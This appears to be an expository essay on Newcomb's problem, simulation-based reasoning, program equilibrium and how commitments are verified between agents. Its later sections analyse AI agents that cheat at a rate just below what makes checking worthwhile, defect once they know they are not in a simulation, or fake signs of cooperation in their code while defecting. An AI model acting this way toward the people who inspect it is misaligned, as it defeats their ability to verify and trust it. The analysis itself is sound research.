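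Yudkowsky made the argument from shared computation using the example of Andy and his copy, who choose alike because they run the same computation. The argument works even if the agent is certain it is the original.

The argument from uncertainty works within causal decision theory. An accurate simulation has the same thoughts as the original, so an agent standing in front of the boxes can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, and a causal decision theorist has to count that effect like any other.

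In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that an agent that might be the simulation can influence either its own physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas a timeless agent reasons as if it settled both at once.

### An agent that might be the simulation

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) works through the argument from uncertainty in detail. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, and the agent thinks it has an even chance of being that simulation. Suppose also that the agent would still want the real agent to get as much money as possible if it were the simulation.

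- If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever box B contains.
- If it is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000, whatever the real agent then does.

One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The chance of being the simulation can be far below one half. One-boxing is better whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 1,001. (A threat to punish simulations would exploit the same uncertainty.)

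The figure of $499,500 is half of the $999,000 that the real agent gains if both instances take one box instead of two. Neal explains that a causal agent counts only what its present decision causes, and that there are two such decisions, one in the simulation and one in front of the real boxes. The causal figure therefore does not depend on how closely the two instances match. An evidential agent also treats its choice as evidence about the other instance, so it values one-boxing at $999,000 × R more than two-boxing, where R is the probability that the two choose alike.

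The result depends on what the simulated agent wants. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down once the simulation has decided, so a simulation that cared only about its own future would have no stake in the outcome. It should then choose as if it were real, and a causal agent would take both boxes again. Neal finds such indifference to the real agent bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and is never sure that it isn't the real agent. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would not care about their own future either.

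This reply is not decisive, because a selfish person can care about the person she will become tomorrow without caring about someone in another room who resembles her. The argument from shared computation doesn't require such concern. If a timeless agent is real, box B is full only if the agent's computation yields "one box", so it takes one box even if it would not care about the money as a simulation.

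### Whether the agent can know that it is real

The forum post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* rejects the argument from uncertainty. It argues that if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, the person choosing knows he isn't the simulation, because he knows he is conscious. A reader called this false but doubted that the two sides could settle the disagreement.

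Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it is organized in the right way, whatever its material, and he grants that his conclusion depends on it. On that view, a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Neal thinks that someone who rejects functionalism and is sure the simulation has no experiences should take both boxes.

But an accurate simulation goes through the same steps as the person, including the step "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation". If that step leads the person to take both boxes, it leads the simulation to the same output, and box B is empty. The person may know that they are not the simulation, but this doesn't refute the argument from shared computation, since two calculators can give the same answer without being conscious.

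Some functional decision theorists have tried to extend the argument from uncertainty to cases without simulations. One of them, in a comment that a reader quoted to Schwarz, suggested that a person facing a hard choice might be merely hypothetical, a version of someone in a situation that never arises, and that his decision settles whether he is hypothetical or real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He seems right, because a situation that never arises contains nobody who could wonder which version he is, unlike a running simulation, which is a physical process that might have a point of view.

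Cooper and colleagues consider a less extreme extension. If behavior alone determines what an agent should identify with, the agent could treat the prediction itself as a copy, since the prediction will match its act. It would then assign some probability to being an entity in the predictor's mind. This is harder to accept when the prediction is only a note reading "one box", which matches the act but involves no deliberation.

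### Several simulations

A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works out a case with three simulations in which the agent may also randomize, so that each instance takes one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

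Always taking one box earns $1,000,000, but the agent can do slightly better on average by taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real agent then occasionally gets the extra $1,000, and box B is empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes, which is extremely rare. The best value of p, the probability of taking one box, is 0.999833, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

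Neal cares about the eight cents because he thinks they refute the idea that the real agent and its simulations must all make the same choice. They do refute it for single acts, since one instance's coin can land differently from another's. But the argument from shared computation still holds if the computation outputs the probability p. All four instances then choose the same p, and only the results of their coin tosses can differ.

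Neal also checks that a causal agent would choose this p for itself. The agent has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, in which case its choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

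This is zero at p = 0.999833, so an agent that expects the other instances to use that probability has no reason to choose a different one.

However, the same formula gives a much worse result if the agent expects every other instance to take both boxes, so that p is 0. One simulation can't change a majority of three by itself, so under causal reasoning, taking one box has an expected cost of $250 and no benefit. Each instance therefore takes both boxes, and the real agent leaves with $1,000. A timeless agent avoids this result by supposing that all four instances change together.

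Cooper and colleagues show that when simulations can fully account for how the world depends on the agent's policy, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which instance it is could always settle on the policy that looked best in advance. But there may be other policies it could settle on too.

### Predicting from statistics

Neal doubts that anyone will simulate a person well enough to predict every choice. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and a decision may depend on whether a memory happens to come to mind or a pencil lead breaks. He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulation, but that a predictor could do much better than chance with ordinary statistics, and he describes how.

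The predictor sorts people into categories, perhaps by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To find out how often people in each category take one box, it has to put a sample of them in front of real boxes and deceive them about its record. Asking them isn't enough, because people often don't do what they say they would.

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the smaller category and from a random 13.9% of the larger one, it correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That accuracy is far above the 50.05% at which evidential decision theory begins to favor taking one box.

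For this to be Newcomb's problem, the participants must know fairly little. Someone who knows her category and how the predictor treats it can work out, before she chooses, the chance that box B is full. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

Neal argues that the less informed participant should also take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. Any of these differences might affect both how people choose and what the predictor notices about them. Neal thinks that if the participant knew exactly which differences linked her choice to the prediction, she would clearly take both boxes, just as she would chew gum if she knew whether she had the gene. Since this is true whatever the links are, she should also take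 both boxes when she doesn't know them.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this kind of step. Before the participant learns about the links, her choice is a sign of what is in the box, and afterward it isn't. Ahmed considers these different problems and holds that assuming they must have the same answer begs the question against evidential decision theory. Neal replies with a case in which a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people toward a decision rule that favors smoking. An evidential agent would pay to learn whether it had the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result. Neal calls this clearly irrational, though an evidential theorist could answer that the agent is paying to be able to smoke without receiving bad news.

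His most effective example is an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. It fills box B for all participants if most people in the population would take one box, and for none otherwise. Suppose a participant knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, considers both equally likely at first, and thinks she is typical. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for two-boxing. But box B is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so within any population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the "why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing fails.

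### Accuracy is not dependence

A timeless decision theorist can agree with much of this. Yudkowsky's rule counts only what depends on the output of the agent's computation, and a prediction based on the agent's birthplace and height usually doesn't. So the rule often gives the same advice as Neal, which is to take one box from a predictor that simulates the agent and both boxes from one that uses statistics.

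To see how much dependence the timeless rule requires, suppose that with probability q the prediction follows the output of the agent's computation. Otherwise, other facts fix the prediction, and box B is full with some probability f. The two options are worth:

- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × f × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − q) × f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with f cancel, so one-boxing is better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when q is above 0.1%. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this result, as three examples show.

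| How the predictor works | Accuracy | q | Timeless advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills box B for Scots but not for the English, in a mixed group where 90% of Scots take one box and 90% of the English take two | 90% | 0 | Take both |
| Simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills box B at random | 75% | 50% | Take one |
| Simulates the agent one time in 500 and otherwise fills box B at random | 50.1% | 0.2% | Take one |

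(The first row assumes equal numbers of Scots and English.)

If a predictor runs the agent's computation with probability q and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy is one half plus half of q. A q of 0.1% gives an accuracy of 50.05%, which is the evidential cutoff. The evidential and timeless rules therefore agree about such predictors, but they can disagree when the accuracy has another source. Yudkowsky considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time and draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, which amounts to assuming that q is 98%.

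The predictor in the second row comes from Cooper and colleagues, who use it to show a complication in the argument from uncertainty. The agent chooses once if there is no simulation and twice if there is one, so it is unclear what probability the agent should give to being the simulation. Philosophers disagree about the same question in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" would put the agent's probability of being the simulation at 1/4, and "thirders" would put it at 1/3. A causal agent takes one box with either probability.

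The disagreement matters more when simulations are rare. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability q, a thirder's chance of being the simulation is q/(1 + q), and a halfer's is q/2. A causal agent that reasons as a thirder takes one box when q is above 0.1%, as a timeless agent does, but the threshold for a halfer is almost 0.2%.

The predictor in the first row is adapted from an objection in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Most ways of predicting someone don't involve running her algorithm. The predictor may know only that she is Scottish, or may have painted the transparent box her favorite color. Functional decision theorists would then treat the link between the prediction and her choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. But MacAskill argues that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Abram Demski, a researcher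 who commented on a draft, suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation.

It would certainly lose some. Anyone drawn to one-boxing because one-boxers tend to be rich will find that Scots who take one box are rich too. But Yudkowsky could hardly treat every reliable correlation as a reason to act, because he would then have to avoid chewing gum. He has to draw a line somewhere between genes and simulations, and a predictor that looks only at nationality seems to belong with the genes.

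MacAskill also objects that any such line will be arbitrary. Suppose a physical process makes some people take one box and also puts money in their boxes. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes. Now suppose that someone instead observes the process, predicts what it will make people do and fills the boxes accordingly. Functional decision theorists would presumably now take one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that one in a series of tiny changes, each making the process slightly more like a predictor, should reverse the right choice.

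If dependence comes in degrees, the reversal is less strange. The advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly with q, from −$1,000 to $999,000, passing through zero. Evidential decision theory has a similar switching point at a predictor accuracy of 50.05%. But this answer requires a way to determine q in a given case, and nobody has provided one.

Statistics don't always make q zero, either. Suppose the predictor in Neal's impersonal problem bases its prediction on 100 people. Of these, 45 take one box and 40 take both, whatever the agent's computation yields. The other 15 run the same computation as the agent on the same inputs. If that computation yields "one box", there are 60 one-boxers and every box is full. If it yields "both boxes", there are only 45 and every box is empty. A timeless agent that knew this would take one box. Neal would still take both, since the sampling is over. Whether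 any real sample is like this depends on how often two strangers run the same computation.

### How far the binding reaches

In the easiest case, the simulation is an exact copy of the agent with the same inputs, so the two outputs match unless the hardware fails. Neal notes that this would be simple to arrange for an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor could copy the program and run the copy faster in the same artificial surroundings. He leaves open what such a program should do, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one. The number of conscious beings could affect the probability the agent should assign to being the simulation, but not whether the two runs give the same output.

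A copy with the same reasoning may behave differently if its inputs differ. Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations, from decision-theoretic copies, which act alike in every relevant situation but may see different things. Suppose Andy's simulation sees a clock that shows 7:30, while Andy sees one that shows 8:00. If Andy knows about the difference, his best policy is to take one box at 7:30 and both at 8:00, which earns $1,001,000. A careful predictor therefore gives the simulation the same clock reading, just as the experimenters in Yudkowsky's story played the copy the same recording.

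Copies with different inputs still share a policy, which lists what to do for each input. Schwarz asks what happens to the rest of the list when an agent supposes that one entry is different. If the theory in fact recommends B in one problem and B′ in another, can an agent who supposes that the theory recommends A in the first problem still assume that it recommends B′ in the second? If the agent can't assume this, the theory will sometimes favor an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different problem. Updateless choice partly avoids this by comparing complete policies, but someone still has to specify which other reasoners share the policy.

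Rough models are harder. Cooper and colleagues imagine identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by testifying against the other whatever the other does, though both do better if neither testifies. Theodora faces the choice twice, because a drug erases her memory in between. In one version, if Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

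F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

When Dorothea switches from always testifying to always staying silent, Theodora's probability of staying silent rises from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea can picture this as Theodora running three simulations of her. Theodora then does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. With three simulations on each of two occasions, Dorothea should assign probability 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the simulations. The method extends to other inexact twins, but Cooper and colleagues show that it can fail if Theodora's behavior jumps as p changes.

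Dorothea learns from this how to use a known degree of dependence, but not how to find that degree from facts about two brains. The formula for F is simply given.

Correlation between similar people is much easier to find. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who must each decide whether to leave a $1,000,000 payment to the other in place or replace it with $1,000 for herself. Suppose all Alice knows about such people is that half of the 100 she has seen left the payment in place. If she leaves it too, her estimate of the probability that Sue will do the same rises to about 50.5%, and if she doesn't, it falls to about 49.5%. If Alice is an evidential agent, that difference is worth $9,900 to her, so she leaves the payment in place. But she has only added one more case to her sample of embezzlers. A timeless agent would need a reason to think Sue's choice comes from the same computation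 as her own.

A friend who predicts the agent's choice by working through her reasons step by step may be a rough model of her, but a friend who goes by her nationality is not. MacAskill counts knowledge of past behavior among the ways of predicting without running the agent's algorithm, but a forecast can depend on a computation that the forecaster never runs, as the scribe's notes depended on the calculator in Paris. If the agent faced the same boxes last year with no relevant difference, a record of that choice shows her computation's output. A record that shows only that she is stubborn has a much looser connection to her present decision.

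### Whether a physical fact settles which computation is running

MacAskill's deepest objection is that no fact about the world determines whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then negates it. If foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is right. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore how many boxes the agent should take, would then depend on an arbitrary choice about how to read the predictor's symbols.

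The calculator example alone is a weak objection to the timeless rule. Anyone who sees 7,336 on our calculator knows that the foreign one shows −7,336, and a graph can represent both with one node for the sum and an arrow to each display. Similarly, we can tell exactly what Andy does from a simulation that prints "two" whenever he would take one box. It is enough for the timeless rule that one computation determines both outputs, whether or not we call the two processes the same algorithm.

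MacAskill also gives a stronger version of the objection. Most accounts of physical computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. There are many such mappings, and under one of them, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's computation. If the agent then supposes that its output is different, it must also suppose that the economy is different. That difference would matter far more than $1,000, even though it has nothing to do with the choice.

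A defender could answer by restricting which mappings count. To read Andy's choice off the economy, someone would have to know the choice already and build the mapping to fit, whereas people can learn his choice from a simulation without already knowing it. Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune suggest also testing whether two outputs remain correlated for someone who knows all their shared physical causes but hasn't done the calculation. Andy and his simulation pass this test, but the link between a Scot's choice and a prediction from nationality should disappear for someone who knows enough about how nationality affects people. These restrictions would exclude most accidental matches, but they are only a sketch of an account, and MacAskill could fairly ask for a complete one.

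The test also leaves open what would have happened if the computation had given another output. Schwarz points out that we understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, but a function's output has no time or place. He adds that an agent who supposes a different output presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which rules that output out, so the agent's beliefs no longer obey the ordinary laws of probability.

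Falling back on the argument from uncertainty would not avoid MacAskill's objection. Neal relies on functionalism to claim that the simulation is conscious, and functionalism too requires facts about how a system is organized. If those facts depend on how we choose to interpret the system, so does whether the simulation contains a conscious being that the agent could be.

### Same output without control

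A reader of Schwarz's post pointed him to a 1991 paper by the philosopher John Leslie, who considered someone with a perfect clone. If this person kills a bird with a stone, he ensures that his clone kills one too. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation".

The thrower can rule out only the outcomes in which he and his clone decide differently, so saying that he "ensures" the clone's throw suggests a power he doesn't have. He can't arrange for the clone to throw while he keeps his own stone. If a cosmic ray jolts his arm and he misses, his clone still hits. And the clone ensures his throw exactly as much as he ensures the clone's. When people say that a choice "binds" a simulation, they can mean only that the chooser and the simulation won't decide differently.

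Suppose a predictor copies an agent on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent commits to taking one box by signing a contract. The copy doesn't know about the contract. It takes one box only if the agent's computation yields "one box" without a contract, in which case the agent didn't need to sign.

A simulation therefore gives the same output as the agent when it runs the same computation on the same input. If the output is to randomize, only the probability of each act has to match. This applies to a rough model only to the extent that its output would have been different if the agent's had been, and to a statistical forecast only if the people the statistics describe ran the agent's computation. This does not make an agent keep its word. If its computation outputs "both boxes" once the predictor has gone, its simulation takes both boxes too, and the real agent finds box B empty.

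## How another party can know that a commitment is real

A disposition to keep commitments changes what other people do only if they can detect it. Yudkowsky conceded this when he discussed McClennen's game, in which Column wants Row to trust that Column will pass up an extra point. He wrote that "a purely mental resolution by Column might fail to reassure Row", and that Column might need to take an outward step that Row can verify, as countries do in diplomacy. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the predictor is accurate, without explaining how.

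Most people who have to decide whether to trust someone are more like Row. An agent dealing with them needs a separate precommitment unless they can find out how it will choose. Since the 1980s, game theorists and computer scientists have studied this question using players that are computer programs, which other players can read or run.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described a simple prisoner's dilemma in a podcast interview (Filan, 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Each player can either add 1 to its own payoff (defect) or add 3 to the other player's (cooperate). The table lists the row player's payoff first.

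| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more, so both defect and get 1, although they would each get 3 by cooperating. Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered the program "cooperate if the other program's code equals mine, otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

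At least two other researchers had described the same program in the 1980s. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique.

A causal decision theorist would submit CliqueBot, since the text of one program affects what the other does. CliqueBot doesn't weigh consequences. The players are more like Schelling's house buyer, who made an enforceable bet, than like an agent choosing between boxes. A designer can use program games to work out what to build if others will be able to inspect it, but they don't settle how an agent should reason if nobody built it that way.

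Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can give players any payoffs that their strategies make possible, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to punish it. In Oesterheld's game, that minimum is 1. One player could therefore submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time, but only if the other player always cooperates. The first player would average 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player would accept this because it would otherwise get 1. Being able to read each other's commitments thus makes unfair demands credible as well as fair offers, and Oesterheld said he has "very mixed feelings" about results of this kind.

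CliqueBot is also fragile. Both programs defect if one copy has an extra space or comment, or writes the same rule in a different order, as "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two players who talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but two groups that independently had the same idea would probably write it differently and defect against each other.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

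Barasz and his colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, wanted programs that respond to what another program does instead of how its author wrote it. Their FairBot uses the ordinary axioms of arithmetic to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

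It is not obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then goes as follows:

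1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate.
2. "Both cooperate" is therefore true if it is provable, and the formal system can prove this much from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

It matters that the programs look for proofs of cooperation. If they instead looked for proofs of defection, and defected when they found one, the same argument would show that they both defect.

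Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so scores one point less than it would by defecting. The paper's PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger formal system, because ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator and gains the extra point.

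No real program can search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, which can still cooperate if they consider long enough proofs. A harder problem is that an agent must be able to prove things about the other program. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this may be impossible if the program is a large neural network.

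Barasz and colleagues consider their version of the prisoner's dilemma analogous to Newcomb's problem, and FairBot's role is similar to the predictor's. But FairBot checks only whether the other program will cooperate, not why. A program that cooperates because it has calculated that FairBot would detect defection passes the check just as easily as one that follows timeless decision theory.

### Running the other program

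A program can also determine what another will do by running it. The simplest such program runs the other and copies its choice. If both players submit this program, each run of one starts a run of the other, so neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018) offers a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*, a program that cooperates with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If ε is 5%, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain of simulations, so two such programs need about 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies it. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

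Cheating this program lowers the cheater's average payoff. The other program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't cooperate in one and defect in the other, except by chance. Each time it cooperates, it gives up 1 and has a 95% chance of getting 3 back, for an average gain of 2.85. A program that always defects averages 1.15, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

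Programs that rely on proofs can also cooperate with programs that rely on simulation, as Oesterheld explained in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies the first program's move, so the proof is easy to find. Both programs therefore cooperate.

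Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. He is not sure that this is a mistake. An opponent might randomly submit either an unconditional cooperator or a program that checks how you treat unconditional cooperators and then treats you the same way. If you are facing an unconditional cooperator, you might be inside a simulation that the checking program is running.

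With three players, the method may never finish. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 95% starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how many layers of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the process has to stop. This lets programs that simulate each other reach essentially all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

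Without shared randomness, another party can't know that a commitment is real, because a player can cheat rarely and at random. Suppose Alice defects 1% of the time, and the other two players must act together to punish her effectively. Each simulates her separately, so one may catch her defecting while the other sees nothing wrong. The first then punishes her alone, which may not deter her.

### Paying to check

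In these models, the players can read or run each other's programs without reducing their own payoffs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when only one player can simulate the other and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble invest her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to test what the AI will do.

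If Bobble's AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to cheat. The stable result, apart from the one in which Alice still walks away, is a mixture:

- Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly what the test costs.
- Alice tests the AI five times out of six. If Bobble cheats, it has a one in six chance of getting $150,000, which is worth the same $25,000 as cooperating.

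Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the test were cheaper, Alice would not use it more often, but Bobble would cheat less. If it cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth using.

Cheap simulation doesn't always help both sides, as other examples in the paper show.

| Game | Effect of cheap simulation | Who benefits |
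|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | Alice can afford to trust the AI | Both |
| One player wins by guessing the other's number | The guesser always wins | Only the simulator |
| The simulated player gains if the other sees it make a choice it would not otherwise make | It can now make that choice, and the other has to adapt | Only the simulated player |
| Partners share a profit, and one protects the money with a password | The other could learn the password, so the partnership never forms | Neither |

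In the third game, the simulator can end up worse off by simulating, even if simulation is free and voluntary. Without simulation, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the other player expects to be simulated, it can commit to a different move, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

Kovařík and colleagues study a broad class of games that they call generalized trust games, in which both players would be better off if one of them could visibly commit to a single act. They prove that when simulating that player takes few resources, an outcome that is better for both becomes possible, provided the simulator's payoffs determine a clear best reply. Simulation therefore replaces a binding device in these games.

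Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which always makes a forecast and acts on it, Alice checks only if she has enough to gain from checking. If everyone were trustworthy, she would not.

### Being just trustworthy enough

The 2023 results assume that simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, with discouraging results.

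In one version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to borrow $100,000 from Alice. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do.

Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend to it after checking. The same reasoning leads him to 98%, and eventually to just over 83%. At exactly 5/6, Alice's expected gain from lending is

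5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0.

The lender can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to check, and without checking she has no reason to lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, this kind of simulation can't produce a stable result that is better for both players. Many promises have this structure, including the hitchhiker's promise to pay the driver after he rescues her.

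Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose a more secure arrangement earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but lets Bob steal only $25,000. Alice switches to this arrangement once the robot's probability of cooperating falls below about 88%. The switch is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep that probability at about 88%, where full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice before the cost of checking. Both players can then profit, although Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects.

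Unpredictable randomness can help when cooperation depends on privacy. If a program picks its password at random, someone can inspect how it makes decisions without learning the password.

### Watching the same simulation

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, considered two agents that watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. A single simulation does not lead them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents see it, they know they are in the real world and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

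The outcome changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device refuses to run another. An agent about to act then knows how many levels are below it but can't tell how many are above. It has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and consider defecting in Oesterheld's game:

- If the agent is real, which has probability 0.01, it gains 1.
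- If the agent is in a simulation, which has probability 0.99, everyone above it sees the defection. The real agents then defect, which costs it 2.

Defecting therefore loses 1.97 on average. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the chance of running another simulation is at least one third. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round.

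Like the argument from uncertainty about being a simulation, this result holds within causal decision theory. But the equivalence with repeated games means that the unfair outcomes possible in those games are possible here too. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts a bad deal whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to agree to use such a device only if they think it will leave them better off.

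The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality, which may be hard to arrange for very capable agents in complicated situations. A more basic problem is that the other party could supply fake code or change the program after sharing it. An agent that reads or simulates the wrong program learns nothing about the other party's actual commitment.

People also may not want to reveal all of their code. In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld named partial access as a direction for research. For example, you might know the instructions that someone gave a language model but not the model's weights. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the players learn only how similar their programs are. Oesterheld said that this can leave only the good outcomes stable, whereas full access also permits extortion.

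### Agents nobody can read

Nobody can read a person's source code. Some institutions are easier to inspect, because they have public laws and constitutions, and outsiders can question or observe the people who work in them. Oesterheld compared a government's policy of never negotiating with terrorists to a line in a country's source code. Unlike a program, a government can reinterpret or ignore its rules.

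*How can humans make precommitments?*, an online discussion, offers several substitutes for readable code. *How can humans make precommitments?* begins with someone asking why a person would ever carry out a threat that has already failed. The replies suggest the following:

- **Reputation.** Someone who breaks one commitment will find it harder to make others believe the next.
- **Emotion.** Pride, honor, duty and guilt can make people keep commitments that no longer benefit them. One person suggests practicing on small promises, such as what to have for lunch.
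- **Contracts.** These can set a penalty for breaking the commitment, as the house buyer's bet did.
- **Delegation.** A company can hire a negotiator who gets paid only if she reaches a certain price, so she has no reason to accept a worse one.

Contracts and delegation work by changing someone's incentives. The other party can check the contract or the negotiator's terms and doesn't need to know how the agent reasons. Contracts and delegation are precommitments of the kind that timeless decision theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

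Reputation can keep even a causal decision theorist honest, but it is less useful in a final or secret transaction, or when the stakes are much higher than before. For example, a long record of repaying small loans is weak evidence that someone would repay a million dollars.

Emotion is the closest substitute for the disposition that timeless decision theory describes, because it can make someone keep a promise even when nobody would find out if they broke it. But other people can't see directly whether someone feels bound by a promise. They have to infer it from the person's face, tone and history, and a skilled liar can imitate some of these.

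### Only appearing committed

One person in the discussion posted under a throwaway account to keep the ability to "pretend to make precommitments". Programs can also fake commitments, as in an early tournament that Oesterheld recalled. Many entries decided whether to cooperate by looking for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembered it, the winner included those words and defected anyway.

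Yudkowsky writes that causal and evidential agents would choose to "imitate" a timeless agent. He means that they would rewrite themselves, so a predictor that examined them afterward would find a real disposition, whereas the tournament winner imitated only the signs of one.

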